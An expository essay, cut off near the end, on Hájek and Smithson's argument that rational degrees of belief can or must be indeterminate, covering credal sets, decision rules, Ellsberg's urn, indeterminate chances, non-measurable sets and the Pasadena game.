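# Hájek and Smithson's argument that rationality can require indeterminate probabilities

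## Sharp and indeterminate degrees of belief

In *Rationality and Indeterminate Probabilities*, a 2012 paper in *Synthese*, the philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson argue that a rational person can have degrees of belief that exact numbers do not capture. They add, cautiously, that such beliefs "may even be" required, so that in some situations a person who settled on exact numbers would be making a mistake. Both claims conflict with the usual form of Bayesianism, the theory that treats belief as a matter of degree and applies the mathematics of probability to it.

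### The Bayesian background

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the orthodox view a rational person's credences form a probability function, *p*. It assigns every proposition a number, assigns 1 to whatever must be true, and, where two propositions cannot both hold, assigns "one or the other" the sum of their numbers. Learning goes by conditionalization: someone who learns *E* and nothing more changes their credence in *X* to

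*p*(*X* | *E*) = *p*(*X* and *E*) / *p*(*E*).

Learning that a fair die has landed on an even number raises an agent's credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a bet that wins $50 if it rains and loses $4 otherwise. To an agent who cares only about money and has credence 0.2 in rain, the bet is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = $6.80. Refusing is worth $0, so the agent accepts.

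A credence is sharp if it is a single number. Critics of sharpness represent an agent's credences with a set of probability functions, called the agent's credal set, instead of a single function. The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest (strictly, the infimum and supremum, since the values may approach a bound without reaching it). When the agent learns something, they conditionalize every function in the set on it.

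Whatever is true under every function in the set is true of the agent. In the handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani imagines someone whose credence in snow in London ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 for a certain New Year's Day and from 0.01 to 0.05 for Midsummer's Day. This person definitely thinks the winter snow is more likely, but it is indeterminate whether their credence in it exceeds 0.3. The set also contains more information than the ranges do, as a coin example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) shows. If the coin's bias is wholly unknown, the probabilities of heads and tails each range from 0 to 1, but they add up to exactly 1 under every function, a fact that the ranges alone don't record.

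### Unknown numbers and missing numbers

A range of numbers can mean two different things. In the first case, the agent has a sharp credence and the range lists hypotheses about its value. The agent may not know the value, or a psychologist may have measured it only as between 0.3 and 0.5. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls this imprecision and compares the agent's state of belief to the contents of a black box. An orthodox Bayesian can accept imprecision of this kind, since nobody expects people to know their own credences to four decimal places.

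Indeterminacy, in Levi's sense, is a feature of the agent's beliefs themselves. An agent may know their own mind completely and still regard several probability functions as fit to use in weighing options, with no fact about which one is really theirs. Levi holds that even "superhumans" should sometimes be in this state, and that it can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence does not warrant a number. Many later writers use "imprecise" both for this state and for a sharp degree of belief that is not fully known. Hájek and Smithson use "indeterminate", and their thesis would be trivial if it concerned only sharp degrees of belief that are not fully known.

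The orthodox position, which Levi calls strict Bayesianism, is that a rational agent must recognise a single probability function for computing expected utilities. Human beings may fall short of this through poor memory or limited powers of calculation, but it remains the standard of rationality. Elga writes, "Perfect rationality requires one to have sharp degrees of belief." Elga leaves open whether two people with the same evidence may have different credences, and insists only that each person's credences be sharp.

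Levi thought it confusing to call the rejection of this standard a kind of Bayesianism, although by 1999 he was defending his own view under the name "quasi-Bayesian". Hájek and Smithson, by contrast, present their conclusion as a claim about what a Bayesian agent may or must believe.

### The argument from thin evidence

The best-known argument for indeterminate credences appeals to the agent's evidence. Suppose the agent knows that one coin is fair and that another comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. A credence of 1/2 in heads fits the fair coin, because the agent knows the chance, or objective probability, of heads. The orthodox Bayesian will probably also assign 1/2 to the mystery coin, because nothing favours heads over tails. But then the same number represents solid knowledge about the fair coin and near-total ignorance about the mystery coin. James Joyce,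 a philosopher who defends credal sets, distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is even for both coins, from its weight, which is much greater for the fair one. A credal set can represent this difference because every probability function in the set assigns 1/2 to heads for the fair coin, while the values for the mystery coin range from 0 to 1.

Elga, though an opponent of the view, supplied its most quoted example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? The case lacks even a symmetry to suggest a number, and more computing power would not obviously help. The statistician Peter Walley concluded that scarce evidence calls for indeterminate beliefs. Mark Kaplan complains in *In defense of modest probabilism* (2010) that orthodox Bayesians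 ask inquirers for a precision that their evidence often does not warrant. In earlier work he had gone further, saying that they set the wrong ideal because the person who reaches it is "not giving evidence its due".

Defenders of indeterminate credences need some account of how wide the spread should be. Roger White formulated, but did not endorse, the proposal that credences should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. If the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the credal set must include every value in between. Joyce accepts a weaker version, as Mahtani explains. Suppose the agent also knows that the coin was drawn at random from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads had a partner equally biased towards tails. Joyce then permits a sharp credence of 1/2. Without that knowledge he requires the full spread, so he thinks rationality sometimes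 requires indeterminacy. Others think rationality only permits it, and let an agent with the same slight evidence choose a sharp credence instead.

Orthodox Bayesians can reply that the difference between the coins shows up in how credences respond to new evidence. If a coin lands heads once, the credence that it will land heads again stays at 1/2 for the fair coin but rises to 2/3 for the mystery coin, assuming the agent began by treating all its possible biases as equally likely. A single probability function can therefore represent the weight of evidence. It gives no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin before any toss, since both bets then have the same expected utility, but that is a defect only if the preference is reasonable.

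They can also say that a credence of 1/2 is suspended judgement. But whether a credence treats possibilities evenly depends on how one describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives an example from climate science with two quantities, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Each is the inverse of the other, so an agent who spreads credence evenly over the possible times spreads it unevenly over the possible rates, and has therefore taken a view about the rates. Representing suspended judgement by the set of all probability functions avoids this problem.

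A harder objection is that the complaint about arbitrary numbers also applies to intervals. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, asks what could make [0.2, 0.8] the right credence in toothpaste, rather than [0.2, 0.80001]. Evidence too vague to determine one number is presumably too vague to determine two endpoints. A defender of indeterminate credences could allow both intervals, but then the orthodox Bayesian can equally allow several sharp credences. Carr proposes that an agent with vague evidence should be uncertain about which credence to have, and that this uncertainty is compatible with having a sharp one. The objection has less force for the mystery coin, where the evidence leaves every bias open and the endpoints 0 and 1 are not arbitrary. It seems a serious difficulty for the jellyfish and for most questions people care about.

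Hájek and Smithson give three arguments, none of which depends on the agent's evidence being thin. They start from the interpretation of behaviour, the possibility that chances are indeterminate, and the Pasadena game, a gamble with no defined expected utility. Carr thinks that, of the considerations they raise, only indeterminate chance suggests that rationality requires indeterminate credences rather than just permitting them. In their abstract, Hájek and Smithson make a stronger claim about the Pasadena game, that no sharp credence could satisfy both of two demands they attribute to rationality.

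### Choosing with a credal set

A single probability function gives every option one expected utility. A credal set gives an option a range of them, and ranges can overlap, so the instruction to maximise expected utility no longer settles what to do. Three replacements matter most:

- *E-admissibility* permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set.
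- *Maximality* forbids an option only if some one alternative has higher expected utility under every function in the set.
- *Maximin expected utility* picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents in AI research, uses this rule.

An option that is best under some probability function in the credal set cannot be worse than the same rival under all of them. Every E-admissible option is therefore also maximal, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of such rules, notes. Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) gives an example of a maximal option that is not E-admissible. An agent can bet on a hypothesis, winning $55 if it is true and losing $45 if it is false; bet against it on the same terms; or decline both bets. The credal set includes every probability *x* from 0 to 1 for the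 hypothesis. Betting on it has an expected value of 100*x* − 45 dollars, which is positive when *x* is above 0.45. Betting against it has an expected value of 55 − 100*x* dollars, which is positive when *x* is below 0.55. At least one bet beats declining whatever *x* is, so declining is not E-admissible. But neither bet beats declining for every *x*, so declining is maximal. Maximin selects declining, because either bet could have an expected loss of $45.

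Levi takes this to count against both maximality and maximin, because declining is not best under any of the probability functions the agent is in doubt between. Walley, who favours maximality, replies that the agent may also be able to toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. That option is worth $5 under every function, so it beats declining, and maximality then forbids declining too. More generally, E-admissibility and maximality agree whenever all such random mixtures are available, though Levi responds that they seldom are.

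The decision rules can disagree even when the agent is not totally ignorant. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, and six options, one of which pays a fixed 2.35. Maximin selects the fixed payment, maximality permits it along with three others, and E-admissibility rules it out. Troffaes also notes that maximin usually yields a single choice however little the agent knows, whereas the other two rules leave more options open as the credal set grows.

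### Ellsberg's urn

The standard test for these rules comes from a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent will draw one marble at random. Before drawing, the agent chooses between a bet on red and a bet on blue, and then, as a separate problem, between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "blue or yellow". Each bet pays one unit of utility if it wins and nothing if it loses.

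Many people choose red over blue, and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow". In both cases they take the bet whose chance of winning they know. Someone who maximises expected utility with sharp credences cannot have both of these strict preferences. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the credences in the three colours, preferring red to blue requires *r* > *b*, but preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*.

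The agent now has a credal set in which red always has probability 1/3, blue has any probability *b* from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − *b*.

| Bet | Expected utility, given *b* | Range across the credal set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | *b* | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − *b* | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Maximin ranks options by their lowest values. Red wins by 1/3 to 0, and "blue or yellow" wins by 2/3 to 1/3, which matches the common pattern of choices. Ellsberg's own, milder rule takes a weighted average of an option's lowest value and its value on the agent's best estimate, with more weight on the estimate the more the agent trusts it. If that estimate makes blue and yellow equally likely, the rule gives the same two choices unless the agent trusts the estimate completely.

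E-admissibility permits either bet in both problems, because each bet is best under some function. When *b* is below 1/3, red beats blue and "red or yellow" beats "blue or yellow"; when *b* is above 1/3, both results reverse. Maximality gives the same answer because each problem has only two options, so an option that is never best is worse than its one rival under every function. Both rules therefore permit the common choices and the opposite ones.

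Levi accepts this. In his view, an agent who picks red has not judged it better than blue, and so need not use the same probability function in the next problem. He allows but does not require maximin as a tie-breaker among E-admissible options, which would yield the common pattern. He also treats the case differently if the agent must choose both bets at once. Red together with "blue or yellow" then pays exactly one unit whatever the colour, but so does blue together with "red or yellow", so maximin no longer favours the common pair over the other.

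The philosopher Katie Steele has pointed out that a credal set makes sense of the common choices in the urn case only if the beliefs themselves are indeterminate. If the set listed guesses about an unknown sharp credence, some function in it would have to fit both choices, and none does.

It is less clear how much this shows about actual people. The pattern has turned up in many experiments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work by Ken Binmore, Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in which it was rarer than the literature had suggested. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it without credal sets. People offered a bet in ordinary life have reason to suspect that the other side knows something they don't or can rig the odds, and they may carry that suspicion over to the urn. Someone with sharp credences who thought the odds might be rigged could make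 the same choices.

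## The arguments from behaviour and from chance

### Interpreting behaviour

Hájek and Smithson's first argument assumes a version of interpretivism, a view about what it is to have beliefs and desires. On this version, a person's mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that make the best sense of what the person is disposed to do. If several probability functions explain these dispositions equally well, no further fact makes one of them the real one, so the person's credences are indeterminate.

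Suppose Ana would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow than a 3-in-10 chance of $100, but would rather have a 7-in-10 chance of $100 than the ticket. She has no settled dispositions about the chances in between, so every credence in rain between 0.3 and 0.7 fits her behaviour. Someone who rejects interpretivism could say that she has an exact credence, perhaps 0.55, that nobody has measured. An interpretivist cannot, because on that view there is nothing to measure beyond her dispositions.

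If someone forced Ana to choose between the ticket and a 5-in-10 chance, a behaviourist might conclude that she likes the one she takes at least as much as the other. But indecision differs from indifference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to tell them apart. Adding a dollar to the ticket's prize would make Ana prefer the ticket if she were indifferent, but she may still have no preference if she is undecided. Her dispositions can therefore reveal a gap in her preferences, even though she always picks an option when forced to choose.

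The argument so far shows only that someone could have indeterminate credences. It does not show that such credences are rationally permissible if the gaps in Ana's preferences are a fault, as many orthodox Bayesians think. Their completeness axiom requires a rational person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Given completeness and some further axioms, a person's preferences among bets determine a single probability function. An orthodox Bayesian can therefore accept interpretivism and tell Ana to make up her mind. Kaplan would reply that this can commit her to more than her evidence supports, but that repeats the argument from thin evidence, to which interpretivism adds nothing.

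A result in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory offers interpretivists something stronger. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions as pieces of news, and even a complete ranking usually leaves the probabilities open. Suppose a probability function *p* and a utility function *u* fit someone's ranking, with *u* scaled so that its average over all possibilities is 0. Then for any constant *c* small enough to keep 1 + *c·u*(*X*) positive, the following pair fits the same ranking:

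*p*′(*X*) = *p*(*X*)(1 + *c·u*(*X*)) and *u*′(*X*) = *u*(*X*) / (1 + *c·u*(*X*)).

If someone has credence 1/2 in rain, and rain has utility −1 and dry weather utility 1, then setting *c* to 0.4 gives a credence of 0.3 in rain and leaves every preference unchanged. The ambiguity goes away only if utilities are unbounded both above and below. An interpreter who relied on preferences alone would therefore have to count most perfectly rational people as having indeterminate credences. But an interpreter might remove the ambiguity by also considering which events a person judges more likely. And if rational people normally have indeterminate credences, it is odd to call having them a requirement of rationality.

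All of this depends on interpretivism, and Hájek had already criticised views of that kind. In *What are degrees of belief?* (2007), Lina Eriksson and Hájek describe a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. The monk might be confident of rain without caring whether it rains. A utility function that values every outcome equally makes sense of the monk's behaviour when paired with any probability function, so interpretivism seems to imply that the monk's credence in rain ranges from 0 to 1. Elliott reports in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019) that many philosophers now dismiss preference-based accounts of belief out of hand, partly because of such cases.

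An interpretivist could count what the monk would do if he came to want something. But if hypothetical dispositions count, Ana may have more of them than first appeared, and they may pick out a narrower range of probabilities. Hájek and Smithson don't contradict Hájek's earlier work, because they assume interpretivism only for the sake of this argument. Still, a reader who rejects interpretivism because of the monk example has no reason to accept the argument's conclusion.

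### Could chances be indeterminate?

The second argument starts from chances in the world rather than from the mind. Hájek and Smithson describe a world that plausibly has indeterminate chances. They then argue that rationality requires credences to line up with hypotheses about the chances, so a rational person who takes the chances to be indeterminate will have indeterminate credences too.

One way to make sense of such a world starts from frequentism, the theory that the chance of heads is the limit of the share of heads in an endless sequence of tosses. In some sequences, that share has no limit. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, with each block twice as long as the last. The share of heads is 5/7 after 7 tosses, 5/15 after 15, 21/31 after 31 and 21/63 after 63. It is exactly 1/3 at the end of each block of tails, and gets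 closer to 2/3 at the end of each successive block of heads. It never settles, because each block is longer than all the earlier ones together. A frequentist could say that the chance of heads in this sequence is undefined, or that it is the whole range from 1/3 to 2/3.

However, the pattern is too orderly to be a good example of chance. Anyone who spotted it could predict every toss, which suggests that each toss has a chance of 0 or 1. A less regular sequence might still have exact chances that are high for a while and then low.

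The engineer Terrence Fine and his colleagues studied models that avoid this difficulty. They were interested partly in electronic noise in quartz oscillators, whose long-run averages seem to wander. A process is stationary if the probabilities governing it are the same at every time. For an ordinary stationary process with bounded values, a standard theorem implies that the long-run average settles with probability 1. Fine's group showed that lower and upper probabilities permit stationary models in which the averages stay bounded but do not settle. Such a model needs neither a visible pattern nor drifting chances. It is harder to establish whether any physical system behaves this way, because every actual run is finite and an ordinary model with slow drift could also fit it.

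Christian Fröhlich, Rabanus Derr and Robert Williamson turned the idea into a general theory in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023). Where frequencies have no limit, they use the cluster points, the values to which the frequencies come arbitrarily close infinitely often. These determine lower and upper probabilities, which in the coin sequence are 1/3 and 2/3. Conversely, they prove that with finitely many possible outcomes, they can construct a sequence whose cluster points form a set chosen in advance. Indeterminate chances are therefore as coherent as frequentism itself, though few philosophers today are frequentists.

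In *Imprecise Chance and the Best System Analysis* (2019), Luke Fenton-Glynn argues for indeterminate chances without using infinite sequences. He starts from David Lewis's theory that the laws of nature are the statements in whichever system best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with the facts. The chances are the probabilities in that system. But there seems to be no single correct way to weigh a gain in simplicity against a loss of fit. Several systems may tie for best, and one might give an event a probability of 0.30 while another gives it 0.32. Lewis hoped that one system would turn out to be clearly best. Fenton-Glynn thinks that probably hasn't happened, at least for the chances in sciences other than fundamental physics, and that those chances are therefore indeterminate. This is the more troubling case for orthodox Bayesians, because it concerns the actual world and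 one of the leading theories of chance.

Borderline cases can have a similar effect. *Vague Chance?* discusses an urn in which some marbles are clearly red, two sevenths are clearly orange and the rest are in between. The chance of drawing a red marble is at least the proportion that are clearly red and at most 5/7. The paper also points out that if there is sometimes no fact about which of two draws is more likely, chances do not obey the probability calculus, contrary to what philosophers usually assume. Someone who represents the chances with a set of functions can reply that every function in the set obeys the calculus.

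### Matching credences to indeterminate chances

Lewis's Principal Principle says that someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.6, and has no other evidence bearing on the outcome, should have credence 0.6 in heads. The natural generalization is that someone who knows that the chance is the interval [*a*, *b*] should have the credence [*a*, *b*]. *Imprecise Chance and Chance-Credence Coordination*, by Fenton-Glynn, proposes a principle that implies this, so that indeterminacy in known chances carries over to rational credence. Fenton-Glynn notes that the principle can also be used to test other claims. Someone convinced that rational credences are always sharp could presumably use it to argue that there are no indeterminate chances.

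The agent need not be certain that the chances are indeterminate. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 that a coin's chance of heads is exactly 1/2 and credence 0.1 that it is the interval [1/3, 2/3]. Their credence in heads should then range from 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/3 to 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.483 to 0.517. A small credence in indeterminate chances produces only a little indeterminacy, but orthodox Bayesianism allows none. An orthodox Bayesian must therefore either give indeterminate chances zero credence or reject the generalized principle.

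Hoek (2020), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, gives a reason for ruling out indeterminate chances. Scientists usually test a hypothesis by asking how probable it makes the data, and Hoek argues that these methods presuppose an exact chance for every proposition about the outcome of a chancy process. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 1/1,024. If a rival hypothesis sets the chance of heads at [1/3, 2/3] on each toss and the bounds multiply, the probability of ten heads runs from about 0.00002 to 0.017. The result then favours the fair coin by 58 to 1 at the lower bound but the rival hypothesis by 18 to 1 at the upper bound, so it is unclear what an experimenter should learn from it.

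This is a serious problem, but it isn't obviously a reason to think that every chance is exact. Chances might be exact in most places where scientists look, in which case the usual methods would work there and fail elsewhere. Hoek's argument is more persuasive as a challenge to defenders of indeterminate chances, who need to explain how anyone could learn from experiments that might involve such chances.

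Miriam Schoenfield's objection is to the claim that credences should be indeterminate, whatever the chances are like. Schoenfield argues that if accuracy is all that matters in belief, rationality cannot require indeterminate credences, and it is hard to see how it could even permit them. A simplified version with one proposition shows the difficulty. Let the inaccuracy of a sharp credence *c* be (1 − *c*)² if the proposition is true and *c*² if it is false, and suppose that some interval has inaccuracy *s* if the proposition is true and *t* if it is false. There are two cases:

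- If √*s* + √*t* is at least 1, some sharp credence is at least as accurate as the interval whether the proposition is true or false. Accuracy then gives no reason to prefer the interval.
- If √*s* + √*t* is less than 1, some sharp credence is less accurate than the interval whether the proposition is true or false. Accuracy would then rule out that credence even for someone who knew that it matched the chance exactly.

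For example, one might measure the inaccuracy of [0.4, 0.6] by the squared distance from the truth to the closest value in the interval. The interval then scores 0.16 whether the proposition is true or false, while a credence of 1/2 scores 0.25. This would make 1/2 the less accurate choice in both cases, but it can't be a mistake to have credence 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads. A defender of intervals can reply that an interval's inaccuracy is not a single number, or that rationality involves more than accuracy. Hájek and Smithson's second argument seems to need one of these replies, because a proposition with an indeterminate chance still turns out either true or false.

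Carr's alternative, a sharp credence plus uncertainty about what to believe, is more promising. Someone could have credence 0.5 that the next object out of the bag will be toothpaste, while thinking it quite possible that the evidence supports 0.4 or 0.7. This accounts for much of what an interval was meant to explain, including the person's hesitation and their readiness to defer to someone who understood the evidence better. It works less well for indeterminate chances. Someone certain that the chance is [1/3, 2/3], and certain that credences should match chances, has nothing left to be uncertain about. This is presumably why Carr takes the argument from chance more seriously than the other two. To resist that argument, an orthodox Bayesian needs to dispute the principle that credences should match chances.

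### Spinners and sets without a size

In 2022, Yoaav Isaacs, Hájek and John Hawthorne argued in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances* that some propositions cannot have a precise probability, so they must have either an indeterminate probability or none. Their main example is a spinner that stops at a random point on a circle. The spinner is fair, so rotating a set of points never changes its probability. An arc covering a third of the circle has probability 1/3. But in 1905 the mathematician Giuseppe Vitali described a set of points so scattered that it cannot be assigned a length. The whole circle consists of an infinite list of non-overlapping rotations of this set. If these sets have precise probabilities, they must all have the same one, and if probabilities add up over infinite lists, the total must be 1. But the total is 0 if each set has probability 0, and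 infinite if each has a positive probability.

Such sets are called non-measurable. The inner measure of a set is the size of the largest measurable set inside it, and the outer measure is the size of the smallest measurable set that contains it. Isaacs and colleagues use these as the lower and upper probabilities. A set and its rotations then get the same interval, and the intervals preserve distinctions that would be lost if non-measurable sets had no probability. For example, a set with bounds of 0 and 0.0001 is surely a worse bet than one with bounds of 0.25 and 0.75.

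The agent then moves from indeterminate chances to indeterminate credences by the generalized Principal Principle. Dorr (2024), in *Does Non-Measurability Favour Imprecision?*, points out that the three authors need only a permissive version of the principle, because they claim only that indeterminate credences are rationally permissible. They do not repeat Hájek and Smithson's suggestion that indeterminacy may be required. Dorr argues that even the permissive version is false.

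In Dorr's main example, a fair coin toss decides which of two identical-looking spinners an agent receives. Each has a lamp that lights when the pointer stops at a white point. On the boring spinner, the white points cover a third of the circle. On the interesting one, they form a non-measurable set with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. The agent spins thirty times, and the lamp lights ten times. Ten is the expected number for the boring spinner, and Dorr thinks it obvious that the agent should become more confident of having that one.

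The generalized principle doesn't allow this. If the lamp stays off *m* times in *n* spins, the probability of that exact sequence on the boring spinner is *L* = 2^*m*/3^*n*. On the interesting spinner, its lower chance is 0 and its upper chance is 1. Since the two spinners are equally likely at first, the probability of having the boring one, after the spins, is *L*/(*L* + *k*), where *k* can be anything from 0 to 1. The upper probability is therefore 1, and the lower probability is

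*L*/(*L* + 1) = 2^*m* / (2^*m* + 3^*n*).

After the thirty spins, the agent's lower probability for having the boring spinner has fallen from 1/2 to about 5 in a billion. No other results would have raised it. Even an agent who starts with a credence of 0.9999999 in having the boring spinner ends up with a lower probability of about 0.05 after these results. Dorr assumes that nobody can become more confident of something while their lower probability for it falls, and concludes that no results could make the agent more confident of having the boring spinner.

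One might reply that the interesting spinner must have some fixed chance of lighting the lamp, even if the size of that chance is indeterminate. The upper chance of "on, then off" would then be 1/4 instead of 1, since a fixed chance of 1/2 makes that sequence most likely. Dorr answers that the spinner has no memory, so nothing ties one spin to the next, and that the story could in any case supply a different interesting spinner each time. Even a fixed chance wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the lamp has lit ten times in 29 spins, a fixed chance of 10/29 fits the results slightly better than 1/3 does, so the lower probability of having the boring spinner is still just below 1/2.

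Defenders also can't dismiss the example as a fantasy, because a similar problem arises in real physics. Physicists have good evidence about how quickly free neutrons decay. Dorr asks us to consider the hypothesis that a neutron's chance of decaying in any given period is [0, 1]. If a physicist starts with any positive upper credence in this hypothesis, the lower credence in every rival hypothesis heads towards 0, whatever the experiments find. This is a more damaging form of Hoek's worry about learning. The physicist could avoid this result by giving the hypothesis zero credence, but Dorr thinks it dogmatic to begin an inquiry that way if indeterminate chances make sense at all.

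Dorr's replacement is a weaker principle, on which credences should stay between *a* and *b* if the chance is [*a*, *b*]. It agrees with Lewis's principle whenever the chance is exact, and it puts nearly the same constraint on someone who knows that the chance is [0.49, 0.51] as on someone who knows that it is 0.5. But it permits a sharp credence, so it blocks Hájek and Smithson's second argument as well as the later one. An agent who knows that the chance of heads is [1/3, 2/3] may have credence 1/2, or 0.4. This leaves some arbitrariness, since nothing favours one of these numbers over another. Dorr accepts it on the grounds that demanding a principled basis for every feature of a person's credences leads quickly to scepticism.

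Other critics question the fairness assumption. They use a 1947 result that the surface of a sphere can be divided into four sets, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, such that *B* is a rotation of *B*, *C* and *D* combined, and *C* is a rotation of *A*, *B* and *C* combined. In *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, Goodsell and Nebel show that if rotations never change how likely a set is, the whole sphere is as likely as the empty set. *B* is then exactly as likely as *B*, *C* and *D* together, and adding *A* to both sides makes *A* and *B* together as likely as the whole sphere. That leaves *C* and *D* together no more likely than the empty set. But *C* is also as likely as *A*, *B* and *C* together, and adding *D* to both sides makes *C* and *D* together as likely as the whole sphere.

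Isaacs and colleagues must reject the principle that adding the same set to both sides preserves a comparison. Goodsell and Nebel think this undermines their argument for intervals, because without that principle every set can have a sharp number, such as the midpoint of its inner and outer measures. Thong (2024), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, reaches a similar result for a random point in a cube. On Isaacs and colleagues' proposal, either adding the same set to both sides can change a comparison, or *X* can be at most as likely as *Y*, and *Y* at most as likely as *Z*, without *X* being at most as likely as *Z*.

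Thong also proves that credal sets avoid this problem, if one proposition counts as at most as likely as another when every function in the set gives it no higher a probability. But Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne deny that their intervals come from sets of probability functions, and call the credences they defend "nothing like sets of precise probabilities." They could accept credal sets, but they would have to weaken the idea of fairness. A credal set can give a region and its rotation the same lower and upper probabilities, but on the sphere its functions cannot all give every region the same probability as its rotations.

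Goodsell and Nebel offer Hájek and Smithson a better argument along these lines. It assumes only that rotating two regions together never changes which is more likely. Given some other plausible principles, this implies that some pairs of regions are not equally likely even though neither is more likely than the other, so probabilities cannot all be sharp. Goodsell and Nebel are still inclined to keep sharp probabilities. The weaker assumption no longer captures the idea that a region and its rotation are equally likely on a fair device, and they argue that it also conflicts with ordinary judgements about what is likely.

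More recently, Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, questions whether anyone needs a credence about a non-measurable set. The usual proofs that such sets exist rely on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. Robert Solovay showed in 1970, with a mild additional assumption, that a weaker axiom is consistent with every set of real numbers being measurable. Li takes this as strong evidence that nobody can construct a non-measurable set explicitly, and argues that nobody could then check whether a pointer had landed in one. On this view, scientists may ignore such sets, and a rational person may have no credence about them. Dorr's spinner examples avoid the difficulty because God colours the points and wires up the lamp, which an experimenter could not do.

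If Li is right, the spinner gives nobody a reason to adopt indeterminate credences. But Li's reply doesn't extend to Hájek and Smithson's original argument from chance, because unstable frequencies and tied systems of laws concern ordinary events that anyone can observe.

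## The Pasadena game, and whether indeterminate beliefs can guide action and learning

### A gamble with no expected value

Hájek and Smithson's third argument starts from a gamble that Hájek and Harris Nover introduced in 2004. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the player receives (−1)^(*n*−1) · 2^*n*/*n* dollars. The player wins $2 if the first heads comes on toss 1, loses $2 if it comes on toss 2, wins about $2.67 on toss 3 and loses $4 on toss 4. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility, however large the sums become.

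The probability that the first head comes on toss *n* is 1/2^*n*. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms come to ln 2, or about 0.69. But the total depends on the order, and Nover and Hájek argue that no order is privileged. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, take two positive terms for every negative one, (1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + …, and get 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. Any other total is possible too. To reach 100, one adds positive terms until the sum passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below 100, and so on. The sum can always cross 100 again, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity. The game therefore has no expected utility.

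The problem spreads to other options. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that going for a walk will lead to the game. Dividing every term by a trillion still leaves the positive terms and the negative terms with infinite sums, so the walk has no expected utility either. If staying at home carries a similar chance, expected utility theory cannot compare the two.

Regularity is the requirement to give positive credence to every possibility that the evidence has not ruled out. An agent with a sharp credence of 0 in playing the game violates it, while an agent with any positive sharp credence gets no advice about what to do. Hájek and Smithson propose a credence with a lower probability of 0, which is supposed to let the agent act, and an upper probability above 0, which is supposed to keep them open-minded.

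Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, doubts that rationality requires positive credence in the game. Perhaps people know some physical law that rules it out. And even if giving credence 0 to some enormous gain is overconfident, it doesn't follow that rationality requires positive credence in every way of spreading probability over gains and losses. But Wilkinson thinks a similar problem arises without the game. In the distant future, life might spread to clusters so far apart that no single disaster could destroy them all, and the average life might turn out good or bad. Wilkinson models this with a distribution of total value that has no expectation. Someone who ranks actions by the expected total value of all lives would then face the problem in every choice. A lower probability of 0 looks less attractive here, because it means taking seriously a probability function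 that rules out such a future.

### Which decision rule gives the guidance?

Suppose an agent's credal set contains functions that assign every probability from 0 to 1/1,000 to playing the Pasadena game. The agent must choose between $10 and $5, and the choice doesn't affect whether it plays the game. The options have expected utilities of 10 and 5 under the function that gives the game probability 0, but neither option has an expected utility under any of the other functions.

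Maximality permits both, because $10 does not have the higher expected utility under every function. Maximin gives no answer, because neither option has a lowest expected utility if some of the values are undefined. E-admissibility does better because it permits only taking $10, which has the highest expected utility under one function, while taking $5 has the highest under none.

This depends on how one treats the undefined cases. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* states standard decision theory so that an act is permissible if no alternative has a higher expected utility. On that wording, every function that gives the game a positive probability permits taking $5, and E-admissibility also fails to guide the agent. It gives guidance only if the agent may ignore those functions. But then the agent may also ignore them when applying maximality and maximin, and all three rules select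 $10.

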